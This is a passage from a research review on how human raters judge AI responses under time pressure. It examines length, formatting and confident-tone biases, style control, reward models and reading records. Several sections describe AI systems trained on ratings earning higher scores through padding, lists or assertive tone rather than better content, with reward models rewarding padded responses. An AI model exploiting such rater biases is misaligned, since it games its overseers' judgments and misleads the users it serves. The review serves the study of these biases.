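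For one group that learned the clothes from pictures, the most noticeable item was also the most reliable clue, and 71% of people fitted take-the-best and 24% a compensatory rule. For another group the order was reversed, making the bag the most reliable clue and the coat the least. Only 29% of that group fitted take-the-best, and 53% fitted a compensatory rule. The title's "most people" therefore refers to nine of the 17 people in this second group, and the difference between this group and the other three was barely significant (p = .046).

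Nobody in the reversed group made choices that fitted a rule starting with the most noticeable clue. People used that clue along with the others. Of the nine who used a compensatory rule, six made choices that fitted the equal-weight version, which counts the worst clue as much as the best. For responses A and B, equal weights are enough to change the choice from A to B.

Take-the-best was also the slower method in the reversed group, although it was faster in the other three. Platzer and Bröder infer that ignoring a conspicuous clue takes effort. If so, a deadline might make it harder to ignore, but their experiment had no time limit and so didn't test this. Some participants may have doubted that witnesses would notice a bag more reliably than a coat. The researchers report the same effect with a story about forged paintings, where that doubt doesn't arise.

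Practice may reduce the problem. Orquin, Bagger and Mueller Loose (2013), in *Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements*, found that as people made repeated choices, the way information was presented drew less of their attention and useful information drew more. Professional raters get plenty of practice, but their attention may not shift in the same way if they seldom find out whether they were right.

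### From packages to text

The time scales in these experiments are far too short to apply directly to raters. Preference overtook brightness at 200 milliseconds, whereas a rater might have 30 seconds to compare two responses. But preference took over once people had seen enough to recognize the snacks, and this took longer when they were also counting. Raters can see length and layout as soon as a response appears, but may need minutes to judge whether it is correct. A visible feature could therefore dominate for much longer with text than with snacks.

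Unlike a snack's brightness, which doesn't improve its taste, length can also be informative because a longer response has room to cover more of the question. How strongly length and formatting affect actual ratings of AI responses is a separate question.

More time helps only if the rater can eventually judge the attribute that takes longer to assess. Sullivan and colleagues' students had no time limit, yet health still had no lasting effect for about a third of them. Similarly, a rater who lacks the mathematics to check a proof may rely on length and tone as much after ten minutes as after one.

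## Experiments on judging texts and speakers under time limits

Rating AI responses takes more reading than choosing a snack or a package, and is more like grading an essay or deciding whether to believe a witness. Psychologists have studied both of those judgments in people who were short of time or attention, but few of the experiments can show that a deadline makes people rely on surface cues. To show that, an experiment has to limit time itself, because distraction or boredom may have different effects. It also has to vary the cue separately from the quality of the text or speaker, as the snack experiments did with brightness and taste.

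### One essay, two supposed authors

*The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) reported three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. In one experiment, people graded an essay whose author was supposedly either Ashkenazi or Sephardi, two Jewish ethnic groups in Israel. The supposed author's ethnicity affected grades more under time pressure. This experiment meets both requirements because the researchers varied the time pressure, and the ethnic label was not evidence of that particular essay's quality.

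Kruglanski and Freund attribute the result to what they call epistemic freezing, in which a person forms an early idea of the answer and then becomes less aware of alternatives and of evidence against it. Time pressure encourages people to settle on the early idea, while fear of making a mistake that others will see encourages them to keep looking.

The graders need not have decided that ethnicity mattered more when they were hurried. Suppose a grade is an average of what the grader finds in the essay and what the grader expected beforehand:

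Grade = w × quality found in the essay + (1 − w) × expected quality

In a hypothetical case, an essay deserves 80, and a prejudiced grader expects 76 from authors in one group and 70 from authors in another. If the grader reads carefully and gives the essay a weight w of .9, with the rest on the expectation, the same essay gets 79.6 or 79, depending on the supposed author's group. If the grader skims and w is .5, it gets 78 or 75. The gap grows from 0.6 points to 3 because the essay counts for less, although the prejudice is no stronger. A surface cue can gain influence in the same way when a hurried rater reads less of an AI response.

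Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to have a larger effect on people who feared evaluation than on people who didn't. Someone who doesn't expect to have to justify a grade may settle on an early impression even with an hour to spare. An experiment on raters whose work nobody checks could therefore find a small effect of deadlines because the raters were careless even without them.

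In their other experiments, time pressure made people rely more on what they learned first about a person and adjust their probability estimates less from an initial number. The result for first impressions may be relevant to long texts, where a strong opening can come well before an error. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, a 1985 follow-up, confirmed that result in three experiments, but only one varied time pressure. Researchers have since found that first impressions also affect tired people more, so a deadline may be just one of several things that make people want to finish.

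### Cues in place of arguments

Two theories of persuasion from around the same time offer a more general account. Shelly Chaiken distinguished systematic processing, in which people examine what a message says, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as "experts are usually right". Richard Petty and John Cacioppo similarly distinguished a central route, through the arguments, from a peripheral route, through cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. In both theories, people examine the arguments closely only if they are willing and able to.

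Length can act as a cue of this kind. A reader may find a proposal convincing because it lists six reasons, without asking whether any of them is good. This reader is roughly following the rule that more support makes a stronger case, which works fairly well when people don't pad their arguments. A reader who examined the reasons might prefer a proposal with two good ones.

A deadline mainly affects whether people can examine a message, while low stakes affect whether they are willing to. The two are easy to confuse because both lead to less careful reading. But a motivated person with two minutes may spend all of them on the main argument, which a bored person with an hour may never reach. Pieters and Warlop found that motivated shoppers skipped the pictures on packages more, while hurried shoppers skipped them less. Evidence that length sways uninterested readers would therefore not establish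 that it sways hurried ones.

Cues and arguments are also harder to separate than the two routes imply. If someone has good reason to believe that experts are usually right, a speaker's expertise is evidence about the conclusion, just as the speaker's arguments are. Expertise and length differ from arguments mostly in that people can take them in quickly. On this view, a deadline favors whatever evidence is quick to use, whether that evidence is poor or very good.

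### Confident speakers and well-calibrated ones

Confidence is one of the quickest cues to notice in a speaker. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that when people know nothing else about a speaker, they trust confidence because they assume confident speakers are more likely to be right. People stop relying on confidence alone once they learn about a speaker's calibration, or how well the speaker's confidence predicts whether they are correct.

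Here is an invented case in which two witnesses each make two claims:

| | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Witness 1 | Certain, and right | Certain, but wrong |
| Witness 2 | Certain, and right | Unsure, and wrong |

Both witnesses are right half the time. Witness 1 sounds more confident overall, but Witness 2 is better calibrated, because they doubted the claim that turned out to be false.

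People can take into account how well a witness's confidence matches their accuracy. In the two experiments of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After an error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible. MacCoun and colleagues then had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

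Judging speakers by their calibration takes mental effort. Tenney and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, compared adults with children aged five and six in four experiments. Both groups used confidence and accuracy to judge who was credible, but only the adults marked speakers down for poor calibration. Adults became worse at using calibration when they had to do a second task while judging the speakers. This makes sense because a listener has to remember how sure the speaker was of each claim and compare that with whether the claim was true, which is much harder than remembering an overall impression of confidence. In the example, a distracted listener who forgets which claims each witness was sure of will find the two equally accurate and Witness 1 more confident.

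These experiments separate the cue from quality because the speakers' confidence could vary independently of their accuracy. But the 2011 result comes from mental load, not a time limit, and the two can have different effects. In the experiments that Bröder and Newell reviewed, counting digits made people less likely to use take-the-best, whereas time pressure usually makes simple rules more common.

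A deadline could impair judgments of a speaker's calibration more than a second task does. The people in these experiments learned which claims were false, but someone reading an unfamiliar answer has to find that out. A reader with no time to check any claim cannot judge whether the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy, and knows only how confident the speaker sounds, as in the situation MacCoun and colleagues describe.

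### Half a minute for each document

Paid workers who judge search results do work much closer to that of AI raters. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, reported that limiting these workers' time improved the quality of their judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

The workers, in the United States and India, read a description of a search topic and then graded news documents on a four-level scale from not relevant to highly relevant. Maddalena and colleagues measured quality mainly by agreement with grades that other assessors had given the same documents earlier, using Cohen's kappa:

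Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means it is perfect. If chance alone would produce 25% agreement and the workers agree with the earlier grades 62.5% of the time, kappa is .50.

With no time limit, the median worker took about 13 seconds per document. The combined grades of five workers had an average kappa of .50 in the United States and .47 in India. The researchers then repeated the task with the same documents, which disappeared after 15 or 30 seconds. The average kappa was .49 in the United States and .50 in India with the 15-second limit, and .47 and .48 with the 30-second limit, so these limits made almost no difference on this measure. Agreement with an older set of yes-or-no judgments rose slightly with the 15-second limit and fell slightly with the 30-second one.

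The larger improvement came from a different kind of limit. In the last experiment, each document stayed on the screen for an exact time, and workers couldn't move on early. The researchers held the total working time for each document at about 150 seconds, so they could collect many quick judgments or a few slower ones. These are the results for six of the ten times they tried:

| Seconds per judgment | Judgments combined | Kappa, United States | Kappa, India |
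|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | .54 | .38 |
| 10 | 15 | .46 | .46 |
| 16.7 | 9 | .53 | .34 |
| 25 | 6 | .54 | .53 |
| 30 | 5 | .61 | .50 |
| 50 | 3 | .48 | .49 |

An exact time of 30 seconds is a minimum as well as a maximum, and it is more than twice as long as the median worker chose to spend. The improvement may therefore have come from stopping people from rushing. This fits with the finding that, at least among the American workers, an exact 30 seconds helped but a maximum of 30 seconds didn't. When the researchers combined three judgments at each display time, quality rose with display time up to about 30 seconds and then leveled off. The scores vary a good deal, as expected with only five topics and 40 documents, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

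In another experiment, agreement was only somewhat lower when workers had 3 seconds to view a document than when they had 30. They saw two documents for up to 30 seconds each, then two for 15, two for 7 and two for 3. American workers' kappa was .43, .52, .51 and .39 in that order, and Indian workers' was .40, .43, .36 and .35. Everyone had the longest limit first, when they were still learning the task, which probably made the short limits look better than they were.

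Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, also found that time limits had little effect. Participants had 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge each document's relevance, and the quality of their judgments didn't differ significantly between the limits. When they saw, instead of the whole document, only the paragraph an algorithm had picked as most relevant, they did as well or better and were much faster.

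Both studies manipulated time directly, and they are good evidence that a deadline of 15 seconds or more needn't spoil a judgment about text. But neither varied a surface cue separately from relevance, so workers could have given layout or length more weight without the studies detecting it. Relevance is also unusually quick to judge. A reader can often tell from a headline and a few names that an article is about black bear attacks, and the time that Maddalena and colleagues' workers took did not correlate with document length. Someone checking whether an article is correct can't skim like this. The success of Rahbariasl's excerpts suggests that people need little time once someone has found the important passage for them, but a rater looking for an error doesn't have that help.

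### Quick answers about true and false headlines

Judging truth is closer to the hard part of an AI rater's job. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked 1,012 people whether headlines from social media described real events accurately. Each person saw eight true headlines and eight false ones, and in each set four favored the Republicans and four favored the Democrats.

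Most participants answered twice. For the first answer, they had seven seconds, the average time people in an earlier test had needed to read a headline, and they also had to remember a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. A separate group answered only once, without a time limit or dots. Because the quick answers combined a deadline with a memory load, the experiment can't separate their effects.

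People believed false headlines more when they answered quickly than after they had thought again, while their belief in true headlines hardly changed. The researchers' estimates imply that thinking again cut the odds of accepting a false headline by about a third. For example, if 30% of people accepted a false headline at first, about 23% would accept it after thinking again. A test with 623 other people and politically neutral headlines gave a similar result.

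Political agreement was a cue that varied independently of truth. People were more willing to believe headlines that suited their own party, and this preference was equally strong in quick and considered answers. Hurrying made people worse at spotting false headlines, but it didn't make them rely more on political agreement.

Even so, a cue can gain relative influence without getting stronger, when another cue weakens. Among headlines that suited a person's politics, the odds of believing a true one were about 4.8 times those of believing a false one in quick answers and 6.8 times in considered ones. For false headlines, political agreement multiplied the odds of belief by about 1.2 in both kinds of answer. Truth therefore had less effect in the quick answers, while the effect of politics was about the same, as with the ethnic label in the essay example. The shift in relative influence was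 fairly small because truth still mattered far more than politics.

In the comparison with people who answered only once, however, political agreement did matter more under time pressure for true headlines. The quick answers showed less belief in true headlines that went against a person's politics, but no less belief in those that suited them. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the result was only moderately strong (p = .035), so the comparison within each person is probably the better guide. Still, the single-answer group has the advantage that no earlier quick answer could have influenced its members' judgments.

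People have to read and understand a headline to know which party it favors, so judging political agreement may take about as long as judging whether the story sounds plausible. A deadline that leaves the influence of political agreement unchanged could still increase the influence of a cue that people can see without reading, such as formatting.

### Ten minutes for seven documents

A deadline can also stop people from reading everything. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to study seven documents and write an essay. The participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. In an early test with no time limit, people took about 20 minutes.

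After the essay, participants rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and position on the offer. Those who had only 10 minutes did worse on all three. Among people who worked without AI, the share of correct ratings fell from 50.8% with 30 minutes to 42.6% with 10 for relevance, from 44.3% to 35.3% for trustworthiness, and from 44.4% to 32.8% for position.

This is clear evidence that too little time can harm the evaluation of texts, but weak evidence about how people judge a text they have read. Participants could say they hadn't read a document, and Zhi and colleagues scored that as a wrong answer. These three losses average 9.6 percentage points, or about 0.7 of a document out of seven. People with less time could have lost that much by leaving one or two more documents unread, with no change in how they judged the others. The ratings themselves had no time limit, and the researchers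 didn't vary any surface cue.

Scores may have been low even with 30 minutes partly because of the answer key. It counts a chemical workers' union that supports the company's offer as trustworthy and a newspaper report of a town meeting as untrustworthy, and a careful reader could disagree with either. The key doesn't explain the effect of time, because the same key applied to everyone.

Some participants could also use a chatbot that had all seven documents and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They had access to it for the first third of the time, the last third, or throughout. The essay score is mainly the number of valid arguments, plus points for citing and evaluating sources, minus points for errors.

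| Access to the chatbot | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Trustworthiness, 10 minutes | Trustworthiness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 35.6% | 39.0% |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 35.3% | 44.3% |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes and the worst when given 30. The overall reversal is well supported (p < .001), but the evidence for the individual differences is weaker. With 10 minutes, early access was significantly better than late access but not significantly better than no access. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay scores was significant.

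The chatbot helped people with their essays but not with judging the sources. With 30 minutes, people who had it throughout judged trustworthiness correctly 34.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for people who worked alone, a significant difference. With 10 minutes, the gap was about 7 points in the same direction but could be due to chance. Many people who had early access and little time used the chatbot mainly to summarize the documents. A summary can supply arguments quickly, but someone who reads only the summary may miss details that make a source look reliable or suspect.

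## Length, formatting and confident tone in ratings of AI responses

People comparing two AI responses tend to pick the longer one. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two AI models and choose the better one.

| Feature | Chosen responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
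| Average length | 191.6 words | 159.8 words |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Voters could produce these figures whether they like length and formatting or ignore both. Suppose a strong AI model writes 250 words on average and a weak one writes 150, and voters pick the strong model's response 70% of the time purely because it is more accurate. The chosen responses will then average 220 words (.7 × 250 + .3 × 150) and the others 180, a larger gap than the real one.

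### Adjusting votes for style

Chatbot Arena deals with this problem through a statistical adjustment called style control. An ordinary ranking of AI models gives each model a strength, s, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths, much as a reward model predicts choices from the difference between two responses' scores. Statisticians call this a Bradley–Terry model. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

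P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …))

Each d measures how far the two responses differ on one feature, such as length or the number of lists. Each c measures how well that difference predicts votes between equally strong models. For length, d could be the difference in word count divided by the two responses' combined word count, so comparing a 300-word response with a 100-word one gives 200 / 400 = .5. If c for length were also .5 (an invented figure), the longer response would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models.

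In the example of the wordy strong model, this regression can attribute the wins to the model's strength instead of the length of its responses, if each model's responses vary enough in length to separate the two. But s is only a model's average strength. If a model's longer responses are also more complete, as they may be, c will be above zero even if voters never notice length. Adjusting for length would then remove some real quality from the ranking. The regression therefore can't establish that style causes votes, even if it shows that style predicts them well.

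### Adding one feature and asking people

A more direct method is to change one feature of a response and ask people which version they prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewrites, they were less likely to differ in other ways. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice was used. The researchers also tested four reward models on the pairs.

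| Feature added | People chose that version | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About half the time | Slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |

The people were online workers, except for vagueness, where three of the researchers did the judging because the questions needed expertise.

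The length instruction was to make the response longer and change nothing else, which in practice means padding, and people clearly disliked it. The 33.7% matches 30 of the 89 pairs in which a majority preferred one version, and even with so few pairs the true figure is very likely below half. But individual raters often disagreed. The published agreement rate implies that all three picked the same version in only 14 of the 89 pairs.

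The correlation between jargon and preference in training data can be misleading. Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, it was the preferred one 54.4% of the time, which on its own would suggest that people mildly like jargon. Yet when the researchers added jargon to a response, people chose that version only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary data, responses with technical terms are probably better in other ways too, such as being more precise. The edit may also have added more jargon than a normal response contains, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable.

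The reward models apparently generalized in that way. They were trained on preference data, but they scored the padded version higher in most cases, while people preferred it in a third. So if an AI system trained on ratings writes too much, that is only weak evidence that its raters wanted long responses.

These raters were fairly careful. Each could judge at most three pairs per feature and had to explain every choice in writing, and the researchers warned in the instructions that they would reject work that lacked detail or care. Raters whose work nobody checks may well tolerate more padding than these did.

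### Lists and bold text

Structure was the only feature in the experiment that people strongly favored. They chose the structured response about as often as the reward models did (89.5%), and far more often than in the training data, where it won 65.5% of the time when the other response had no list.

Some of this preference may come from the instructions, which asked people to "pay close attention to the content and formatting". The published wording for the step that removes structure is also identical to the wording for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, because using that wording would have left both versions structured, and people could hardly then have preferred one so consistently. But it leaves some doubt about how the researchers made the plain versions.

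A preference for lists is also reasonable. A reader can find a step in a numbered recipe faster than in a paragraph, so formatting can make a response more useful without adding any information. The preference becomes a problem when raters let formatting make up for errors, which can't be tested using pairs with equal content. A rater who follows the lexicographic rule judges by correctness first and looks at layout only to break a tie. This rater would always choose a correct plain response over an incorrect tidy one, but would show a 100% preference for formatting in an experiment where the content was equal.

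Zhang and colleagues also edited responses, but had only AI judges compare them. When they removed the bold formatting from a response and changed nothing else, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold 89.5% of the time. It preferred the version with lists 75.75% of the time. In the vote data, too, GPT-4's choices favored these features more strongly than people's did.

Their further experiments suggest that even a slight bias among raters toward lists or bold text could matter. They trained a reward model on about 71,600 comparisons and then added a few in which the response with a list always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 comparisons, the model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. For bold text, the same share raised it from 57.5% to 88%. However, they had removed every example with the feature from the main data, so nothing in it contradicted the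 added comparisons. Real ratings include many cases in which the plainer response wins, so a small bias would probably have less effect there.

### Length against correctness

An experiment must set a cue against quality to measure how much the cue counts. Wu and Aji (2023) did this early on with length and factual errors in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions in 12 versions, including correct and incorrect ones of about 50 and 100 words, and edited them by hand where necessary. Crowd workers and a smaller group of experts compared the answers in pairs. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

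| Version | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Compared with a full-length correct answer, crowd workers rated a correct answer half as long 121 points lower, but a full-length answer with several major errors only 66 points lower. For experts, the differences were 133 and 270 points. The two groups penalized short answers about equally, but experts penalized errors much more. The ratings imply that crowd workers would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time, while experts would choose the correct one about 69% of the time.

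The errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, which a reader can doubt without looking anything up. The experts had a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the topics, so careful reading may have been enough to do better than the workers. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but they didn't have to read during that time. The expert ratings are rough because they cover only 200 comparisons.

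Using more raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), people made about 90,000 judgments of AI responses in ten Indian languages. The three people who judged each pair agreed moderately well, with a kappa of .54. But raters who all follow the same cue will also agree, so agreement alone is no evidence that they judged the content.

### When length is a fair sign of quality

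The main objection to treating length as a bias is that a 100-word answer can cover more than a 50-word one, so Wu and Aji's raters may have had good reason to prefer the longer answer. If longer responses usually contain more information, favoring them is a sensible rule of thumb.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) concludes that length affects an LLM judge mainly through the information that comes with it. The paper separates the quality of a response into how much information it contains and how desirable it is in other respects, such as being logical and consistent. In experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, responses written to be detailed beat ordinary ones, and concise responses lost. But a response pasted three times lost to the single copy, and so did one filled with broad, unrelated details.

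This conclusion is about an AI judge, but some evidence suggests the same of people. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters rejected padding. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that people's quality scores rose with length only until responses became repetitive, whereas people who simply liked length would have kept raising their scores.

If the longer response is better in 65% of pairs, a rater who always picks it without reading either response will be right 65% of the time with almost no effort. This becomes a problem when developers train an AI system on such choices. The system can earn a higher score by adding information or by adding words, and adding words is easier. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about formatting, which is easier to change than the quality of the content. As padding becomes more common, length becomes a less reliable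 sign of quality, and the rater's accuracy falls below 65% even though the rater's method hasn't changed.

Length can also be a poor sign of quality in a field where mistakes are serious. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons of AI responses to medical questions, made by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also scored responses for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2, with negative scores indicating a clinically meaningful failure. The preferred responses were systematically longer, yet 49.6% of the accuracy scores for longer responses were failures, compared with 24.1% for shorter ones. For harmlessness, the figures were 49.7% and 22.6%.

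Difficult cases probably call for longer responses and also lead to more errors, so the extra words may not have caused the failures. Accuracy failures rose from 23.7% on questions with short case descriptions to 38.7% on those with long ones. Some specialties were also far harder than others, and the accuracy failure rate for reading heart traces was 86.9%. To test whether length itself causes failures, researchers would have to lengthen responses to the same cases and have clinicians judge both versions.

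The clinicians also seldom voted against their own judgment. In 5,168 comparisons with complete data, they preferred the response they had scored lower for accuracy only 2.1% of the time, and the one they had scored lower for harmlessness 4.0% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize instead that in 39% of votes the preferred response was no more accurate than the other. But in nearly all of those votes, the clinician had scored the two as equally accurate and so had to choose on some other basis.

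They also report that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. On a statistic that is 0 when a model predicts no better than chance and 1 when it predicts perfectly, accuracy and harmlessness together reached .551, and the surface features .588. However, the surface features were length, clarity and completeness, and the last two came from the clinicians' own ratings. Completeness is part of what makes an answer good, and people can hardly judge it without reading closely. A model with all the features reached only .731, far less than the sum of the two figures, so the two groups of features largely predict the same votes. Responses that clinicians found accurate and safe also tended to be longer, clearer or more complete, and the analysis can't isolate the effect of length.

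In the clinical data, experts preferred the longer responses, but length did not guarantee safety. The data don't show that experts preferred these responses because of their length. The clinicians' scores can also be too high, since a clinician who overlooked an error would have overrated the response as well as voted for it.

### Reading a long response and hearing it

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, separated length from information in a different way, by randomly assigning people to read AI responses or hear a computer voice speak them. The 94 participants who passed an attention check rated responses from 100 conversations on a slider from 1 to 100. Longer responses got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was stronger for readers (coefficient 4.92) than for listeners (3.52).

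Both groups judged the same words, so the information in the longer responses can't by itself explain why length mattered more to readers. Readers could see at once how long a response was and skim it, whereas listeners had to play each response to the end before they could replay or rate it. Listeners spent 136 seconds on each pair, compared with 79 for readers. Length would be expected to matter more to readers if some of them rewarded it without reading everything.

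The difference between readers and listeners could have other explanations. Longer responses probably contain more lists and headings, which only readers can see, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from formatting. Long responses can also be tedious to listen to, which would lower their ratings for reasons unrelated to careful judgment. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .045), with a plausible range from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The effect of length among listeners was still more than two-thirds as large as among readers, and that part could well reflect real information.

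The two groups' average ratings also favored the same response in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what chance would produce. Hearing a response evidently changes more than how much its length affects the rating, but the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing from the effect of spending more time.

### Length and the detection of errors

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, studied whether people notice errors in long responses, rather than whether they prefer such responses. They gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an AI system's explanation and conclusion, and asked whether the AI was right. In seven of the 15, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. They then sorted the explanations into three groups by length.

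| Length of explanation | Judged correctly when the AI was wrong | Judged correctly when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The figures are estimates from a statistical model, with 95% ranges in parentheses. When the AI was wrong, people did best with medium-length explanations. Friedman and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a short explanation gives people too little to examine and a long one is harder to follow.

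The evidence is weak because the researchers didn't vary the length of the same explanation. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so each group had only two or three problems on average, and the medium group may have had the most obvious errors. The statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between problems, but it can't reliably separate difficulty from length with so few problems. The length ranges also overlap. Even the "long" explanations had at most 150 words, fewer than the average response in the Chatbot Arena votes.

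Even so, the results give reason not to assume that more explanation helps people catch mistakes. Many participants noticed that the reasoning and the conclusion didn't match, yet people often accepted the conclusion anyway. An experiment with short, medium and long versions of every explanation could test whether medium length really helps. It would need to record or limit reading time, because longer explanations take longer to read.

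### Errors in a confident tone

Unlike length, confident tone is noticeable only after a rater has read at least a few sentences. It may also interfere with how raters judge correctness, if they trust a confident response the way MacCoun and colleagues think people trust a confident stranger.

Hosking and colleagues tested this by asking five AI models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowd workers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors in the responses. A second group scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive the responses were. The researchers also checked a subset themselves to estimate how many responses really contained factual errors.

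| Tone of response | Crowd workers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude responses the workers marked as refusals. The workers missed most of the errors in every tone except the cautious one, and the gap between their count and the researchers' was widest for assertive responses. By the researchers' count, assertive responses contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but the workers marked errors in them less than a third as often.

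The researchers' counts are uncertain. The percentages would fit 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance. But even if the true error rates were equal, the workers still found far fewer errors in assertive responses, so the effect would remain, although its size is hard to estimate.

A bigger weakness is that the AI models wrote new responses for each tone, so the content changed too. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find. The models also refused more often when instructed to be cautious, in 24% of cases instead of 3.5%, so the remaining cautious responses may have answered easier requests. The researchers could probably also tell from the tone which kind of response they were checking.

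A more controlled version of this experiment would edit a single response, keeping every claim and only adding or removing phrases such as "I'm not certain, but". The results would still need careful interpretation, because such phrases carry meaning. A wrong date given with a warning that it may be wrong is better than the same date stated as fact. A rater who cared about calibration, as the adults in Tenney and colleagues' experiments did, would judge the confident mistake more harshly. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported fewer mistakes in the confident responses, so concern for calibration can't explain the result.

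More assertive responses also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of .68. Different people rated assertiveness and quality, so the correlation doesn't come from individual raters giving a response they liked high marks for everything. But better responses may simply sound more confident. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. The workers may have cared little about facts, or they may have missed many of the errors.

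The AI models in this experiment are now old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes or mistakes that are harder to find. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website that has collected more than 250,000 votes on AI responses. They suggest, but did not measure, that features such as length, confidence and emojis may sway voters, and that some voters may not read both responses carefully. If voters skip much of the text, confident tone could matter even more than in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where the workers had instructions to look for errors.

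## Reading records and working time of people who rate AI responses

People who compare AI responses leave parts of them unread even when they have no deadline. The most detailed record is in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The study's website blurred all the text except the words under the mouse cursor, much as Mouselab hides values in boxes. The 300 participants each compared ten pairs of responses and picked the more helpful response in each pair. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The two responses had 272 words on average, and the prompt another 84. Participants had no time limit, but they earned a flat $3, which gave them a mild reason to hurry.

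The raters rarely skipped the opening of a response, but they skipped more and more words towards the end. They missed an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. A stricter measure counts a word as read only if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, they read 55% of the words in the responses. Nobody would reach 100%, because people barely pause on words like "the". The figures leave out the 1.9% of comparisons in which someone read less than a tenth of the text.

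People who leave a response unfinished are using a form of filtration, selecting what to read by its position in the text. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognize the weaker response early and see no need to finish it. Stopping early is sensible when the opening is already bad, but it works poorly when a response starts well and goes wrong in its last paragraph. Skipping may also have influenced some choices, since people may prefer the response they have read more of.

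Raters who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% against 57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the ratings. But agreement is weak evidence, because people who all judge by the opening will miss the same errors later in the text. Agreement was also low overall, at .25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To find out whether skimming does harm, researchers would need pairs of responses where they already know which one is better.

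### Time spent on the preferred response

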